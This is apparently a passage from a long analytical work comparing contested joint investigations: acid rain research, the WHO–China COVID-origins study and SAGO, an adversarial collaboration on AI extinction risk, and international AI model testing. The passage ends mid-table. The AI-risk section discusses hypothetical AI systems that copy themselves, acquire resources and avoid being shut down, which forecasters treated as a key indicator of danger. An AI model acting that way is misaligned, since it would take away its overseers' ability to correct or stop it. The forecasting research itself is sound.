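The case that NAPAP delayed emission cuts starts with how the Reagan administration used it. While the programme was running, officials could call any proposed cuts premature without having to argue that the lakes were worth less than the cost of saving them. Industry also argued that cuts were premature. EPRI Journal (1983), the magazine of the American power companies' research institute, called the next five years critical for research and development, and recommended new coal technology and adding lime to damaged lakes instead of refitting old power stations. If Congress had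 passed the law it eventually passed five years earlier, the country would have emitted very roughly 50 million tons less sulphur dioxide.

U.S. officials had not said what finding would lead them to cut emissions. A study justifies delaying a decision only if its results could change that decision, and the main conclusion about lakes from the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) was close to what the joint U.S.-Canadian work groups had reported in 1983.

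The research was probably only an excuse for inaction during Reagan's first term. The administration disliked regulation and would probably have refused to act anyway, perhaps giving worse reasons. The research more plausibly influenced undecided members of Congress, because a large official programme with a fixed end date gave them a respectable reason to wait for its results.

Another reply is that NAPAP produced useful science at the wrong time. Milton Russell, an economist at the University of Tennessee, takes this view in *NAPAP*, and considers the research unprecedented but the programme only a partial success. In 1980 people suspected acid rain of harming almost everything from crops to human health, and a government that acted on every suspicion would have wasted money. The lake surveys also gave later scientists a baseline for measuring recovery. The 1990 law used each power station's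 1985 emission rate from NAPAP's inventory to calculate permits, so *What Did Happen to Acid Rain?*, from ACSH, a group generally sceptical of environmental regulation, goes too far in claiming that Congress acted "without regard to NAPAP findings". Still, NAPAP helped officials carry out the emission cuts much more than it helped Congress decide whether to make them.

NAPAP may have been both useful and a cause of delay. Publishing short answers to Congress's questions every year or two would have helped, as would starting with a modest cut in emissions. Canada and the European countries that signed in 1985 kept studying the problem while they reduced their emissions. Their early cuts were crude, but research could still improve the next ones. The British programme is open to the same criticism as NAPAP, although it cost far less and produced a finding its sponsors had resisted.

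### Why ozone took only thirty months

The effort to protect the ozone layer also began with promises to do research. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985), adopted in March of that year, has an article on research and systematic observations but set no limits on harmful chemicals. The Montreal Protocol set limits in September 1987. One reason it followed so quickly is that governments had planned for a second step. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* cites a resolution from the Vienna meeting that allowed talks on controls to begin at once, whereas the acid rain convention had deliberately left out any such provision. The discovery of the ozone hole two months after the Vienna meeting added urgency. However, Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, told the Senate that the dangers still rested on theory when governments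 accepted the costs. It also helped that only a few companies made the chemicals, and that American industry dropped its opposition once it had substitutes to sell. In the case of acid rain, whole coalfields depended on the power companies.

### The five questions

1. **What did the parties dispute?** At first they disputed whether sulphur from one country reached another and damaged its lakes. Later they disputed how large a cut the damage justified and who should pay for it.
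2. **Who measured, and who held the evidence?** In Europe, national stations measured by common methods and centres in Oslo and Moscow modelled the results, but the Soviet Union kept its detailed emissions secret. Three academies ran the British-funded study. In North America, joint groups reviewed the evidence and each country also did its own research.
3. **What did they find?** Sulphur crossed borders in large amounts, and it was the main reason that sensitive lakes had turned acid. Damage to crops turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, and the causes of forest damage were more complicated.
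4. **Did any party change its position?** Britain stopped denying that the sulphur travelled, and then spent years disputing the need for cuts. West Germany changed sides over its forests. The CEGB gave way in 1986, probably for a mixture of scientific and political reasons, and the United States did so after a change of president.
5. **How long did it take to reach a binding decision?** Europe took 13 years from the start of the OECD programme to the signing of the 30% protocol, and Britain accepted binding limits three years after that. The United States passed its law just over ten years after signing the memorandum with Canada.

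## The WHO–China study of the origins of COVID-19

In the acid rain dispute, the Soviet Union kept the details of its emissions secret, but its neighbours could measure some of the sulphur that blew across the border. Investigators had no such check on the origins of COVID-19. The first known patients fell ill in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019. Almost all the evidence about them was in China, and outsiders depended on the Chinese government for access to it.

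Scientists have mostly argued over two explanations. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps through the wildlife trade that supplied Wuhan's markets, or a researcher may have caught it while collecting samples or working in a laboratory. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is a leading centre for studying bat coronaviruses, the group most closely related to the virus that causes COVID-19. The Chinese government had a great deal to lose if the cause was a research accident, and it would not have welcomed blame for the wildlife trade either.

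### A mandate to look for an animal source

In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, adopted a resolution on the pandemic. It had over 130 sponsors, according to *World Health Assembly resolution on COVID-19*, a statement by two Australian ministers (Payne and Hunt, 2020). China also joined the resolution, according to The Kashmir Monitor's *WHO unanimously passes resolution on COVID-19 probe*.

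The World Health Assembly's *COVID-19 response* (2020) asks WHO's Director-General to help "identify the zoonotic source of the virus", meaning its source in animals, and its route into people. It does not mention a laboratory accident. The member states therefore agreed on a question that assumed one side of the main dispute was right, which may be why they could all support it. The resolution also calls for an "impartial, independent" evaluation of the international response to the pandemic, but not of the virus's origins.

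WHO and China then negotiated terms of reference. The terms, dated 31 July, commit the study to not excluding any hypothesis (WHO 2020). The first phase consists of short studies in Wuhan of hospital records, deaths, stored blood and the goods sold at markets. The second consists of longer studies, possibly in other countries. The terms suggest testing the stored blood of laboratory workers, among other groups, but include no inspection of laboratories. China and WHO both had to approve the members of the international team. WHO sent ten names in September, and China replied two weeks later that it had no objection.

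These terms were generous to the country under investigation. But WHO has no power to enter a country without its permission, so the alternative was probably no visit.

### Four weeks in Wuhan

The joint team had 17 Chinese members and 17 from elsewhere. Peter Ben Embarek, a food safety scientist at WHO, and Liang Wannian, a Chinese epidemiologist, led it. The international members arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021, more than a year after the outbreak began. They spent two weeks in quarantine, working by video, and then two weeks visiting hospitals, markets and laboratories. Because of health rules, they had to agree on every visit in advance.

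WHO's (2021) joint report with China, published on 30 March, gives "the methods and results as presented by" the Chinese researchers. The visiting researchers reviewed this work, asked questions and obtained some further analyses. The Chinese researchers had searched 76,253 records of respiratory illness from the two months before the known outbreak and found 92 possible cases of COVID-19, but all were rejected after further review. They had also tested more than 80,000 animal samples from across China without finding the virus. At the Huanan market, which many early patients had visited, 73 of 923 samples from surfaces, drains and similar places were positive.

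The report acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The team could get blood samples from only 67 of the 92 possible cases, more than a year after they fell ill, when their antibodies could have faded. The reviewers might also have missed milder cases. The team therefore could not rule out a few earlier infections, though it thought substantial spread before December was unlikely.

### Records that outsiders could not examine

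The most important records concerned the 174 known patients who fell ill in December 2019. About 70% of the first 41 confirmed patients had a link to the Huanan market, compared with only about a third of the larger group. Doctors may at first have looked mainly for patients connected with the market, or the later list may have included people who had a different illness. An epidemiologist would need each patient's record to find out. The workplan in WHO's (2021) annexes to the report includes a review of the raw interviews with early patients. But the joint report says there was too little time for a full joint review of the data on the 174, and recommends one for later. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, told reporters that the team had asked for the individual records and received mainly a summary.

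Blood samples might have shown whether the virus was spreading earlier. The Wuhan Blood Centre collects about 200,000 donations a year and keeps a little of each for two years. When the team visited, nobody had tested the samples from late 2019 for antibodies, so it recommended a joint study. Chinese researchers later tested tens of thousands of samples themselves and reported no confirmed infections. This is useful evidence against widespread early infection, but outsiders still had to trust the results.

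The team spent part of one day at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Staff told them that everyone there had tested negative for antibodies and that yearly external audits had found no problems. Staff also said they had taken a database of samples offline after more than 3,000 cyberattacks. The account of the visit in the annexes records these statements without test results or audit reports to support them. The joint report nevertheless lists the negative tests and good management among its arguments against a laboratory accident.

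Critics also objected to Peter Daszak, the American member of the visiting team, because he led EcoHealth Alliance, which had worked with the institute on bat viruses. WHO had reviewed the members' declared interests and found no conflict, but his presence gave doubters an easy reason to dismiss the conclusions.

### How the team chose its likelihood words

The team considered four ways in which the virus could have reached people:

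| Pathway | Likelihood | Further work proposed |
|---|---|---|
| From the original animal host through another species | Likely to very likely | Surveys of farms and wildlife, and tracing of market suppliers |
| Directly from the original animal host | Possible to likely | Surveys of possible hosts and the people in contact with them |
| On chilled or frozen food | Possible | Tests of leftover frozen goods, and tracing of their sources |
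| Through a laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely | Routine reviews of laboratories worldwide, and follow-up of any new evidence |

The team rated each pathway on a five-step opinion scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely", which the report calls arbitrary. The team did not attach probabilities to these terms, so two members could agree on a term and mean different things by it. For each pathway, the team wrote down the arguments for and against, then agreed on a rating. Every member had equal weight and the workplan required the whole team to endorse the results, so in practice each half of the team had a veto.

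Ben Embarek described the bargaining in a Danish television documentary in August 2021. He said his Chinese counterparts at first did not want the report to discuss a laboratory accident at all, and that the two sides still disagreed about it 48 hours before the end of the visit. The Chinese side finally accepted a discussion on condition that the report did not recommend any specific studies of the idea. He explained the words "extremely unlikely" as meaning improbable but not impossible, and did not say that China had dictated them.

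The rating for frozen food also looks too high. China had traced some outbreaks in 2020 to imported frozen goods, and its scientists had isolated live virus from a package. But the report itself says this route would have been extraordinary in 2019, when the virus was not yet widespread. It was also the only one of the four routes that clearly suggested an origin outside China.

### Criticism, China's reply and the second phase

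On the day the report came out, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said team members had told him they had difficulty getting raw data. He did not think they had examined the possibility of a laboratory accident extensively enough, and he offered to send more specialists. He said in a WHO statement that all hypotheses remained open. The same day, fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, complained that the study had started very late and lacked complete, original data and samples. Scientists from five of those countries had been on the team, but they had served in a personal capacity and could not commit their governments to anything.

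Some of those scientists defended the work. *WHO releases report on global tracing of COVID-19 origins* (2021), from the Chinese regional news site JSChina, quotes Daszak as saying that the Wuhan institute had been more open than he expected. It also quotes Thea Kølsen Fischer, the Danish member, as saying that the team based its discussions only on data and documents.

China argued that it had cooperated at a difficult time and that both sides had agreed to the results. *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), a press briefing by China's National Health Commission, describes nearly two months of talks after the visit that led to consensus on methods, findings and next steps. In response to the complaint about data, Liang said that Chinese law did not allow visitors to copy or remove some of the data, but that both halves of the team had looked at it together in Wuhan.

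Liang and the critics may both have been right. The visitors evidently saw a lot, and few governments would give foreigners their patients' records, especially while American politicians were blaming them for the pandemic. But people who were not in Wuhan could not repeat the analysis. During the International Geophysical Year, by contrast, rival countries each kept a full set of the data.

In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase of the study that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, China's vice-minister of health, rejected the proposal as arrogant towards science and said the search should move to other countries. The joint report helped his argument because it had rated a laboratory accident extremely unlikely and proposed no specific study of one, so he could accuse WHO of abandoning an agreed finding.

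### What SAGO could and could not assess

WHO then handed the question to a new body, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), whose conclusions did not need China's consent. SAGO had 27 members, one of them from China. WHO (2021) asked it to independently evaluate all the findings and advise on the next studies.

SAGO published its main report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, on 27 June 2025. It concludes that most of the available scientific evidence supports an animal origin, but that nobody can yet say when, where or how the virus first infected people. SAGO could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident because it lacked the information to judge. WHO had repeatedly asked China for the health records of laboratory staff in Wuhan and for documents on safety there. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*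 quotes Tedros as saying that hundreds of genetic sequences of the virus from early patients and details of the animals on sale in Wuhan were also missing.

Governments other than China also withheld evidence. WHO had asked Germany and the United States for information too. SAGO had no original raw data from anyone, and Tedros said that neither WHO nor SAGO had seen other governments' intelligence reports on the virus's origins.

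SAGO's wording on the laboratories is much more cautious than that of 2021, although China had still not provided the records that might have justified either conclusion. Fischer was on the 2021 team and also co-wrote the SAGO report, so a change of scientists does not fully explain the difference. The members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO to leave their names off the report, and a fourth member resigned, but WHO published it anyway. This suggests that the need for consent affected the wording in 2021, though SAGO also had four more years of published research to draw on.

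SAGO, a more independent body, did not end the argument either. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reports criticism that it had added almost nothing new. *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* (2025), by Holmes, Rambaut and two other virologists who had long argued for a natural origin, emphasised SAGO's support for an animal source. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of SAGO's original 27 members later restated its conclusion. Governments had hardened their positions before SAGO reported. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a laboratory leak, and the Chinese government issued a paper that cited the 2021 joint study's judgement that such a leak was "extremely unlikely" and suggested looking for the origin in the United States.

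### Why an agreed text may not persuade outsiders

Evidence from an interested party may persuade one reader and not another. Suppose two people each think there is a 20% chance that an accident happened at a laboratory. The laboratory announces that all its staff have tested negative. Both people assume that a laboratory with no accident would certainly announce this. The first thinks a laboratory hiding an accident would make the same announcement only 10% of the time, so her estimate falls to about 2%. The second thinks it would do so 90% of the time, so his estimate falls only to about 18%. If outsiders had taken and tested the blood, the two might have agreed on how much weight to give a negative result.

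The same applies to wording. If one party will sign only a text that calls an accident extremely unlikely, those words will appear whether the evidence is strong or weak, so readers learn little from them. The participants may have had good reasons for their view, but readers cannot tell from the agreed sentence how good those reasons were. AI developers have similar power over outside testing because they control access to their models.

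A refusal to share evidence is usually not enough to infer guilt, because a government may also want to protect patients' privacy, avoid embarrassment or resist foreign pressure. China also held back evidence that pointed towards an animal origin. In early 2023 foreign scientists found genetic data from the Huanan market that Chinese researchers had briefly posted online. The samples, from early 2020, contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This did not prove that the animals were infected, but the data would have been valuable to the team in 2021. Tedros said China should have shared the data three years earlier.

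The joint team could have followed the seismologists of 1959, who failed to agree and attached separate statements of their views. It could have published a shared account of the data and listed the Chinese and international members' likelihood ratings side by side, so that readers could see how far the two groups agreed. China might have refused, but WHO would have lost little by proposing this before the visit.

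### The five questions

1. **What did the parties dispute?** They disputed how the virus first reached people, and in particular whether a research accident in Wuhan could have been the cause.
2. **Who measured, and who held the evidence?** Chinese researchers did most of the work and China kept the records and samples. The international members reviewed the results in Wuhan but could not take all the data away.
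3. **What did they find?** The joint team found no confirmed cases before December 2019, favoured an animal origin and called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. SAGO also favoured an animal origin but said it could not assess an accident without more information.
4. **Did any party change its position?** The study does not seem to have moved China or its main critics. Each side used the parts that suited it.
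5. **How long did it take to reach a binding decision?** Five years after the resolution, when SAGO reported, governments had made no binding decision on access to the evidence or on a second phase. They had acted on related matters without waiting for an answer. China banned the eating of most wild land animals in February 2020, and WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 that gives WHO no power to inspect laboratories.

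## Sceptics and worried experts investigate AI risk together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might wipe out humanity to spend eight weeks working out together why they disagreed. Unlike in WHO's Wuhan investigation, where one party controlled the evidence and had reasons to protect it, nobody involved had records to hide.

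By the end, the two sides could explain each other's arguments but still disagreed almost as much as before. The institute published a long account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), in 2024. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

### Who took part and what they did

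The study grew out of a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never fully taken in the arguments for worry, and others suspected that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics.

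The institute therefore chose fewer people and asked more of each. The eleven sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the risk of extinction below 1% and argued well for that estimate. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

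The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. Each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. They also argued on a private forum. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. Nearly all of these questions would have an answer by 2030.

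The larger dispute was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, in which for at least a million years the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

### Small changes, partly for outside reasons

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the rise in their median is weak evidence that they became more worried.

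The fall in the concerned group's estimates probably overstates the effect of the discussions. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave this growing concern as their reason. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which may have come from the debate. The study had no comparison group that followed the news but did not argue with sceptics, so nobody can say how much of the change the project caused.

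### Measuring how much a question is worth

A good crux must have a reasonable chance of resolving either way, and the answer must matter. The organisers combined these requirements in two measures.

The first, value of information, is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their own uncertainty about the catastrophe. The published figures match a standard formula from information theory, in which the uncertainty of a forecast p is

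H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The logarithms are to base 10. Uncertainty is zero at 0% and 100%, and greatest at 50%. The value of a question is the person's uncertainty now minus the uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down. If they do, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if they don't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.2173 now. It would rise to 0.2575 if the answer is yes and fall to 0.1888 if it is no, and weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.2128. Learning the answer would therefore reduce her uncertainty by 0.0045 on average. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.2173, so the question achieves about 2% of the maximum reduction.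 That would put it among the concerned group's better questions.

The comparison with an oracle makes the two groups comparable. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% starts with an uncertainty of only 0.0034, so no question can be worth much to that person in absolute terms.

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much less two people expect to disagree once they both know the answer. It can be negative, because an answer can also increase their disagreement.

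### The best shared question

The organisers calculated this second measure for all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". For 49 of the pairs, this question would reduce disagreement more than any other.

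The figures that the institute publicised describe the median pair on this question, whom it calls Blake and Yael to keep them anonymous.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

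To work out the expected gap, the organisers needed a single probability of a yes. They took the geometric mean of the pair's odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, which gives √(0.176 × 0.460), or 0.285, a probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is then

22.17% × 30.3 + 77.83% × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The published figure is slightly lower, at 21.48. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where moving from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than moving from 15% to 18%. Multiplying the pair's difference in probability by their difference in log odds gives 1.135 now, 1.603 after a yes and 0.923 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is about 5% below the first. Reducing 22.7 by the published 5.35% gives the institute's figure, apart from rounding. By either method, the best shared question would narrow the gap by only about one point.

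In addition, the gap between their estimates would narrow only if the answer were no. A yes would raise Yael's estimate by almost eight percentage points and Blake's by 0.02, leaving them further apart. Unlike parties A and B in the worked example, Blake and Yael disagree about how much weight the result should carry. A yes would multiply Yael's odds of catastrophe by about 1.5 and Blake's by 1.1.

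Blake is not a typical sceptic. The median sceptic would move from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes, but saw only a 1% chance of that. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a yes was 25%. Some of that group said a yes would make them less worried, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

### Each side wanted different evidence

The questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other. The table gives the median value of five questions, as a percentage of the value of an oracle.

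| What might happen by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| METR or a similar project finds the three abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
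| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |

One question was whether three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of AI risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. But a no was more likely and would make concerned participants more worried, so the question would on balance widen the disagreement.

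These figures are medians for each question, and individuals' own best questions scored somewhat higher. The best question for the median concerned participant had about 5% of the value of an oracle, and the best for the median sceptic had about 10%. Several popular topics, including faster American economic growth and a law requiring companies to test AI systems before deployment, had no value for the median member of either group.

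The participants could also agree that an event was important but disagree about what it meant. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten participants said that such growth would raise the chance of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought that AI useful enough to produce that growth must be under good control, while others thought it must be dangerously powerful. The sceptics and the worried experts were each divided on this, so people who had previously been on the same side would have disagreed about what the growth meant.

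### Closer agreement over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The organisers defined a bad outcome as AI causing human extinction, halving the human population, or lowering average human well-being below 4 out of 10. They then asked when, if ever, one of these would happen.

| Median chance of a bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
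| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The rows do not add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. The sceptics expected any trouble to come later than the concerned group did. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

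The survey changed both the period and the kind of harm, so it doesn't show that the groups disagree mainly about timing. Widening the definition of harm accounts for much of the agreement, even before 2100. At the end of the project, the concerned group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics' estimate, but for the wider set of harms over the same period it was less than five times as high. The gap in percentage points was larger for the wider set, at about 27 instead of 20, and narrowed to 10 only over the full thousand years.

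This agreement also does little to help a government decide what to do now, because a sceptic who expects most of the danger after 2200 can reasonably prefer to wait.

### Why they did not converge

Misunderstanding is the easiest explanation for the disagreement to reject. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and that killing everyone is hard. Sceptics could explain why short-term incentives might make developers careless, and why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being shut down. The organisers judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether the other side understood them. Even so, the lists make it hard to claim that the sceptics had never heard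 the arguments for concern.

Arithmetic explains part of this, because a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of going above 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average. Since the study looked for questions that would matter in expectation, it was almost bound to find little that would move the sceptics. Another reason is that much could change in the seventy years between 2030, when the questions would have answers, and 2100.

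The two groups disagreed more deeply about which evidence to trust. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that anyone could predict it through a long chain of reasoning. The concerned group argued that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, and that slow change in the past is a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. Each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Their forecasts reflect this disagreement. Both groups saw a 5% chance that by 2030 experts would broadly agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, but such agreement would cut the concerned group's median risk estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

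Each group's most valuable question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants may have wanted to conform, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence. The study cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, it suggests that a mixed panel's finding would be more persuasive if each side had chosen some of the panel's members, since neither group gave much credit to the other's experts.

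### How much the study can show

The organisers acknowledge that twenty-two participants are too few to rank most of the questions reliably. They also chose people who disagreed strongly, and many of the concerned group came through the funder's network. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a typical AI researcher or official would respond to the same discussions, and people with less fixed opinions might well have changed their views more.

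The participants' forecasts of their own future opinions were shaky, and few people have much practice at making such forecasts. Concerned participants were asked what chance of catastrophe they would give if AI killed people in two incidents of increasing size. Their median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a similar question. Most of the concerned group had also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their views, yet several then lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention.

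The definition of catastrophe was also narrow. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction misleading. This objection has some force, but the two groups still disagreed when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 32% among the worried experts and 1% among the sceptics.

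*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions the use of single probabilities. If one side of a die certainly has a star and three others may have one, the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and that other mathematical methods express it better. Perhaps some of the disagreement in the study came from asking people to express such ignorance as one number. But even if they had given ranges, the difference between someone near 0.1% and someone near 20% would still have been clear.

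The study's most important limitation is that nobody ran an experiment. In a full adversarial collaboration, the opponents agree on a test, carry it out and see who was right. Here they only agreed on which tests might matter. They exchanged arguments that most of them already knew in some form, so the small changes in their views are unsurprising, and the study is weak evidence about how new data would affect those views.

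New data may not change minds dramatically either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said their studies had shown when each side's theory held, a useful result that a before-and-after poll of probabilities would miss.

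The study also did not cover decisions about precautions. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought the right policy response was the same for a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. People with such views might agree to the same precautions as the concerned group without agreeing on the danger. The organisers could have asked both groups which precautions they would support if METR answered yes, and the answers might have been more useful than the one-point reduction in the gap.

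### What has happened since 2023

The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. It resolves as yes only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities. One dramatic incident, such as an AI system breaking out of a test environment, would not be enough.

The wording is ambiguous. Another reader of the institute's summary asked what counts as avoiding being switched off. A model might meet the condition by renting computers from several companies and restarting any copy that someone deletes, or it might have to break into secure private data centres, which is much harder. During the study, one sceptic had also warned that models might only barely have the three abilities. If the institute does not settle these questions before an evaluator reports, sceptics and worried experts may disagree about whether a model has the abilities. A negative finding could be just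 as contentious, since evaluators cannot find an ability they have not had the chance to test for.

AI has improved faster than many forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups' predictions about timing less, especially the superforecasters'.

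The sceptics do not necessarily see more danger now. They already expected very capable AI this century. They also gave a 70% chance of a yes to a question about AI writing code by 2030, and the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% whether the answer was yes or no. To change their minds, they wanted to see AI systems seeking power or causing harm, not just impressive abilities. Only they can say whether anything since 2023 has met that standard.

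Later surveys need careful reading for the same reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a newer panel of experts whom the institute surveys repeatedly about AI. On average, these experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out that this was not simply a 23% probability of rapid progress. The figure also doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe, and the panel is a different group of people. To find out whether the sceptics of 2023 have changed their minds, someone would have to ask them the original question again.

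### The five questions

1. **What did the parties dispute?** They disputed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and behind that, how far to trust theoretical arguments about something that has never happened.
2. **Who measured, and who held the evidence?** The participants made forecasts, and the institute collected and analysed them. Nobody tested an AI system.
3. **What did they find?** The best shared question would close only about one point of a 22.7-point gap. The groups understood each other's arguments, wanted different evidence, and came closer on a wider set of harms over a thousand years.
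4. **Did any party change its position?** The concerned group's median fell by five points, partly because of outside events, and the sceptics' barely moved. Improvements in AI since then do not show that either group has changed its mind.
5. **How long did it take to reach a binding decision?** The study led to no binding decision and was not meant to. The participants had no power to make one and had not agreed what should follow from any answer, including the answer to the METR question in 2030.

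## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

In 2023, the sceptics and the worried experts argued about AI systems without testing any. Since November 2024, public institutes from several countries have tested AI models together and compared their results. They have published three joint exercises. In the first, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics test and got scores that differed by more than six percentage points.

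The institutes set out to study how to test AI models, not to rank the models or judge how dangerous they are, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to settle the dispute over AI risk. Better testing methods may still bring a settlement closer, but that is an open question.

### Ten members and a new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each has a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops testing methods.

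China is not a member, although its companies also build advanced models. The United States and China discuss AI separately. Because China is not a member, Australia ran extra tests in Mandarin Chinese in the second exercise, and Canadian staff did the work on Cantonese.

In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind AI testing, meant to build trust and help people adopt AI with confidence. It gives no reason for dropping the word "safety". Two leading members had dropped the word from their own names earlier in 2025, when the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

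A government that dislikes talk of AI risk probably finds it easier to stay in a network devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety. However, the new focus gives members less reason to say which results would worry them.

### Three scores for one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model made by the American company Meta. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained model's files.

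The institutes used three public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. The first consists of school mathematics problems. The second tests reading and includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to see whether the model invents an answer. The third tests knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the first two were probably too easy to show differences between good models. The members chose them anyway because they wanted to learn about the testing process.

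| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
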